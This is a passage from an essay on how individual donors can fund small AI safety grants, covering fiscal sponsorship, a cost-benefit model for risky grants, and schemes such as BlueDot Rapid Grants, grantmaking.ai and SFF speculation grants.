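1. The donor, or the donor-advised fund, gives the money to the sponsor, which is a registered charity.
2. The sponsor checks that the project serves a charitable purpose.
3. The recipient signs an agreement. Manifund's *Grant Agreement* requires this before any payment, and restricts the money to the stated project unless the charity approves a change in advance.
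4. The sponsor transfers the money and keeps the records.

Manifund's 5 percent charge adds $500 to a $10,000 grant. For an American who can deduct the whole $10,500 at a tax rate of 30 percent, the grant costs $7,350 after tax, compared with $10,000 for a personal gift of the same size. For a donor who gets no deduction, the only benefit of paying the $500 is less work, which is poor value for a single payment to a friend. A gift to an American charity does not normally qualify for Gift Aid, so British donors need a UK charity that will take the project on.

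Using a charity also means giving up some control. The Centre for Effective Altruism took over most of the payments for Alexander's first round, but it could not pay for activism, or for some grants that would have been hard to explain to the government, such as time off for a researcher to reconsider their career. He had to pay for those himself. CEA also told him that a charity may not let donors influence its grants, so he could not donate to his own programme through it. Manifund does let donors regrant their own money. It piloted this with Gao's programme and now offers it to people with at least $50,000 to give in a year. Manifund still has to approve each grant, which is presumably why it can let the donor choose. People with less can give to a project already on its site.

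### When a small grant does large harm

The cost of a bad grant is sometimes much greater than the sum the donor paid. Let *p* be the chance that a project does serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm, measured in dollars spent at the funding bar. If *k* is the project's value per dollar when things go well, a grant of *G* dollars is worth making only if

(*k* − 1) × *G* ≥ *C* + *pH*.

Suppose a donor considers giving $2,000 to a project worth three times the bar. The gain is $4,000, or $3,500 after subtracting five hours of review. If the grant also has a 5 percent chance of doing $100,000 of harm, the expected harm is $5,000, so the donor should refuse. The same risk would hardly matter for a $200,000 grant to an equally good project, which would gain $400,000. Small grants therefore need stricter limits on risk than large ones, because they have less benefit to offset it.

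Leong and colleagues ruled out any project with significant downside risk. This was a reasonable rule for a round with little time to investigate, but a donor can apply it only to risks they notice. For example, one of Alexander's biology advisers admired a proposal for all it would let people do with viruses, while another pointed out that it could be used for bioterrorism.

Gao's preference for ideas that others hesitate to fund is riskier in this respect. Imagine a harmful project that applies to five donors, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

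1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

This is a form of the winner's curse that can cause real damage. A donor who funds mostly technical research can ask the others why they refused, and can also ask colleagues whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

### Second-hand projects and opportunists

Most rejected projects are harmless but not very good. Alexander's biology advisers recommended one whose science was sound. Then a friend who invests in start-ups asked why the team needed Alexander's money when it had come through an incubator known for funding its teams well. An impressive executive had also disappeared from the team's recent reports, and the friend suspected that the incubator had lost faith in the team. Neither the advisers nor Alexander had thought to look for this.

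A refusal means less in AI safety now than it did when Alexander ran his first round. The field had plenty of money then, so he could reasonably wonder why a good alignment project would come to him. Coefficient Giving is now so short of reviewers that such a project may just be waiting in a queue, though a refusal after two interviews is still a bad sign.

Some applicants also adapt their requests to whatever a donor seems willing to give. Alexander had said that his largest grants would be $50,000 to $100,000, and many people asked for that much whether they needed more or less. Gao's fixed sum avoids haggling but, like the LTFF's old minimum, encourages applicants to pad their requests. Several of Alexander's applicants named the Harvard geneticist George Church as an adviser, which impressed him until he learned that Church had many students and found it hard to say no. Others asked for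 any sum at all so that they could tell a richer funder that Alexander was backing them, which would have put his reputation behind work he had not properly judged.

### Deciding quickly

In the comments on *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a reader asked Zach Stein-Perlman how he handles requests for $5,000 or $10,000. The reader thought that some of these could do as much good as an ordinary $200,000 grant, but that the overhead was very high. Stein-Perlman described roughly this procedure:

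1. Drop anything outside your expertise, unless it looks truly amazing or an adviser strongly vouches for it.
2. If the request is a small version of something you have already investigated, use what you learned then.
3. If someone else is better placed to decide, let them.
4. Investigate properly if doing so has other benefits, such as making you better at judging many similar requests.
5. Otherwise decide fast, and pay if the possible benefit is great and the risk of harm is low.

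He then corrected himself, because this treats small grants as low-stakes. A cheap project can have a very large upside, or do harm far beyond the money spent, and these cases deserve more time. In short, he recommends funding every small request that is within your scope, seems great, and is hard to imagine regretting much more than if you had burned the money. He also warned that being easy to exploit does harm beyond the wasted money, and asked people on the internet not to write to him for funding.

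The rule suits Stein-Perlman better than it suits most donors, because his time is worth more. Suppose 60 percent of small requests that look good are worth nothing, and five hours of checking would expose a third of those. Checking then saves 20 percent of the money on average. This justifies the five hours on any grant above $2,500 for a donor whose time is worth $100 an hour, but only above $25,000 for someone who advises large donors and whose time is worth $1,000 an hour. An ordinary donor should therefore decide quickly about $1,000 but take an evening or two over $10,000, even when the project seems safe.

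Stein-Perlman presented the procedure as untested reasoning about what should work, and said he was not good at finding small opportunities himself. He thought his own area probably had fewer of them than the reader's, and more that could do harm. The procedure is easiest to follow for a request like a student's $500 for travel, which a donor in the field can decide on in minutes. If the same $500 would publicise a dangerous research result, the donor should either decline or find someone qualified to judge the request.

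## Organisations that specialise in small grants

A student who needs $500 for an experiment may no longer need a friend with money, because several organisations now welcome requests of that size. If these organisations fund most of the good requests, individual donors can add little, even when they know the applicants well. The main example behind this objection is BlueDot Impact, the course provider that helped Coefficient Giving assess career grants.

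### How BlueDot could afford $650 grants

In spring 2026 BlueDot Impact reported that its Rapid Grants programme had made 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most recipients were participants or facilitators on its courses who were working on technical safety research. They typically received a few hundred dollars for computing power or paid access to AI models.

Habryka's range for the cost of administering one more LTFF grant goes up to $2,000. If each BlueDot grant had cost that much to administer, the overhead would have been three times the average grant, and a $650 project would have had to be worth more than four times the funding bar. If BlueDot spent only an hour on each grant, at $85, the project would need to be worth 1.13 times the bar.

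BlueDot's early rules allowed it to spend so little time on grants. Under the 2024 terms in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, only people currently on one of its courses could apply, so staff could ask someone who had already seen the applicant's work through the course. The form took less than 15 minutes, and BlueDot aimed to reply within two working days. It reimbursed specific costs and typically refused to pay for applicants' time, so a reviewer didn't have to decide what salary was reasonable or monitor months of work.

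Mistakes also cost little because the grants were small. If one $650 grant in five is wasted, the average loss is $130 per grant. Spending another hour and a half checking each grant would cost about the same, so it would be worthwhile only if it caught nearly every mistake.

### From $50,000 to $4.3 million

BlueDot decided that the programme had worked. It raised the limit to $10,000, still aimed to decide within about five working days, and said it might ask for a call about requests above $5,000. It also widened the scope to include events and community building, because some of the grants it considered highest-impact had not been for computing. Staff had sometimes approached people about work they were already doing and suggested that they apply, much as Becker did with Long. An organisation can therefore also reach people who wouldn't ask, at least within its own circle.

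The original goal was modest. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists the announcement under a title about tripling the $50,000. By November, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, the programme had awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200. That is more grants in about a year than the LTFF ever made. The limit is now $20,000, which can include living costs. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, but course members and people already active in the field are more likely to succeed.

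This growth has weakened some of the features that made the first grants quick to review. A stranger who asks for $15,000 to live on has no record on BlueDot's courses, and BlueDot now pays a lump sum after any required checks. Grantees send a short completion report within 60 days of finishing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found 18 people on BlueDot's staff page in November, including two "Talent Investors" but nobody with a grants title. If those two had spent all their time reviewing grants for 11 months, they would have had about two and a half hours for each of the nearly 1,500 grants BlueDot lists across its programmes, without counting rejected applications. Other staff may well help, but the reviews must still be brief.

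BlueDot concluded that the programme worked, but it was judging its own grants within months of making them. The number of grants is also weak evidence of impact, because some recipients would have found $400 for computing power themselves. The totals do show that an organisation can process small requests in bulk, which many foundations can't or won't do.

### Publishing what reviewers think

BlueDot relies on its own contacts. The donor Anton Makiievskyi started the platform grantmaking.ai in 2026 to give any donor access to other people's knowledge. It is a public list of AI safety projects that need money, where reviewers and other users can post endorsements and comments.

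Brooks (2026) argued in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that experienced grantmakers share their opinions in private conversations that new funders never hear. Each funder then investigates the same projects from scratch. If ten donors each spend five hours, valued at $100 an hour, on the same $5,000 request, they use $5,000 of time, as much as the grant. If one of them publishes a review that the other nine can read in half an hour, the total falls to $950.

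Publication also helps people who know a good researcher but can't afford to fund them. The platform's first round, announced in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, set aside $100,000 of its $1 million as regranting budgets for the best commenters. A colleague with no savings could therefore earn a budget to fund the researcher.

Several endorsements are worth much more than one only if the endorsers reached their opinions independently. In the model from the Long case, the average project is worth 0.5 times the bar. Suppose an endorser rates a project at 1.25, and a donor assumes that the rating has noise of 1. The donor's best estimate is

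0.5 + 0.75/2 = 0.88,

which is below the bar. Three independent ratings of 1.25 would raise the estimate to

0.5 + 0.75/(1 + 1/3) = 1.06.

But if the second and third endorsers copied the first, the right estimate is still 0.88. A reader of the launch announcement worried about this herding and suggested collecting opinions privately before showing anyone the discussion. The team had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others, but decided against it for the first round.

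People are also much more willing to praise a colleague in public than to criticise one. Brooks recognised that public criticism could hurt people and projects, and had not decided how to handle it. One possibility was to show negative comments only to verified funders. In the first round, funders could ask for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders.

A donor who reads only the public page therefore can't tell whether a project without endorsements is undiscovered or privately disliked. A project may also be missing from a public list for a harmless reason. For example, TheZvi (2025), who has advised SFF three times, offers to remove any organisation from the recommendations in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* if it asks.

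### What the $1 million bought

The round offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project and accepted individuals without a legal entity. Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed the applications. Grantees must post public progress updates every quarter, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the round received 581 applications and gave the whole $1 million to 33 of them, an average of $30,303. The organisers screened out 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91.

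At least 58 projects therefore had a reviewer's endorsement but received nothing from the round. Funding them all at the average grant size would take almost $1.8 million. For an individual with $5,000 and no contacts, this list may be more useful than the round itself, because someone experienced has already picked out the promising projects. The donor still needs to ask whether a project has found money since, because the organisers asked applicants to report other funding only while the round lasted, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from the platform.

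Brooks had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. The round was successful, and the organisers published a retrospective in August with many ideas for the future, but by 1 November they had not announced a second round.

### Letting forty people decide alone

SFF's speculation grants are quick because one person can approve them. About 40 "speculators" each have a budget, typically $400,000 to $500,000, and can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request (SFF, 2025). Aaronson (2022), a computer scientist with a popular blog and one of the speculators, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Jaan Tallinn was in effect giving him $200,000 to distribute to charitable organisations as he saw fit.

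SFF does the thorough review afterwards. It treats the grant as an advance on any recommendation from its next full round, so an organisation that has received $50,000 and then wins a recommendation of $120,000 gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the organisation keeps the $50,000.

The round also determines how much the speculator can give next time. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 grants $50,000 to an institute. The evaluators later judge that grant to be worth $33,000 of the best spending in the round. If Tallinn has chosen to multiply such values by three, the speculator's budget becomes

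$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000.

SFF rewards speculators for spotting early what the evaluators will like. This also discourages them from backing odd projects that only they understand, although they can still do so if they accept a smaller budget later.

Forty people with separate networks can cover far more of the field than the LTFF's five managers could in 2019. But applicants must still submit a full application, and SFF warns that they need to provide more information if they want money faster. That much work is reasonable for an organisation with an urgent $50,000 expense, but far too much for a student who needs $500.

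### How much of the gap remains

These schemes reduce the value of a gift by making it more likely that someone else would have paid. A gift to a friend's project worth three times the bar was worth 2 when the chance of other funding was even. If the new schemes raise that chance to 80 percent, it is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

This still assumes that the money freed elsewhere is worth 1. If a scheme's weakest grants do only half as much good as grants at the bar, the first term falls to 0.4 and the gift is worth exactly 1, so the donor's knowledge of the friend adds nothing.

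BlueDot and others now offer grants of between a few thousand dollars and $200,000, which foundations rarely made. The table draws on BlueDot Impact's *Grants* and the November bulletin.

| Scheme | Usual grant | Time to a decision | Awarded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | about 5 days | $4.3M in 1,362 grants |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 12 days | $5.3M in 84 grants |
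| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | $1.5M in 19 grants |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | $25,000–$150,000 | about a week | $140,000 in 5 grants by late September |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | first response within 21 days | €50M planned over 3–7 years |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks or longer | no public grants by November |

Coefficient Giving moved its career development programme to BlueDot in September 2026. A friend who wants to change careers would now apply there, and will probably get an answer in less than six weeks, the foundation's old target. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* asks applicants what the money would change, but doesn't require them to show that the move would be impossible without it. The researcher with a $15,000 experiment, who fitted neither of Coefficient Giving's open programmes, can also apply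 to BlueDot.

Someone who already works full time as an independent researcher and needs another six months' pay has fewer options. Six months costs $50,000 at the LTFF's old rate, which is too much for a Rapid Grant, and the researcher is neither changing careers nor founding anything. The Falcon Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and the GTR fund may help. An individual donor can still help by paying for one or two months while the researcher waits for an answer.

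Geography leaves a larger gap, because BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. An individual donor may be able to support a researcher in Bangalore, though individuals also have to follow sanctions and local rules on foreign money. Even where BlueDot can pay, people who know nobody in AI safety may not hear of its grants, and they are less likely to get one if they apply.

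Researchers are unlikely to include some useful facts in a grant application, especially one that strangers can read. For example, a researcher may have done most of the work on a paper that made a senior colleague well known, or may want to leave a bad collaboration but need two months' rent first. A friend who was told this in confidence can't pass it on to a reviewer, but can still give the researcher money.

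### Giving to a scheme instead

Giving through a small-grants scheme has clear advantages for donors without local knowledge. On a $5,000 grant, a 5 percent fee is $250, while five hours of the donor's own checking would cost $500 at $100 an hour. The fee also pays for more practised reviewers. TheZvi similarly advises people donating small amounts to do only as much checking as is worth their time.

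BlueDot, however, is not an obvious place to send the money. Its chief executive said in September that it had raised $71 million, and the bulletin doesn't list it as accepting donations. Its Rapid Grants total had already passed the $4 million that the bulletin's summer edition forecast for BlueDot for all of 2026. An extra $5,000 would probably replace another funder's money or sit in the bank.

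The Transformative AI Fund is actively raising money, but donors would have to trust it before seeing any of its grants. Lightcone Commons asks for donors with a realistic chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round, which excludes most individuals. Manifund's regrantors or the endorsed projects on grantmaking.ai are therefore a better choice for most people with $5,000 to give.

A donor who knows someone promising should still have them apply to BlueDot first. A refusal shouldn't settle the matter, because BlueDot's reviewer may have spent an hour assessing someone the donor has worked with for years. But the donor should ask the applicant what reason BlueDot gave, and should not fund them if the reviewer noticed a risk of harm that the donor had missed.
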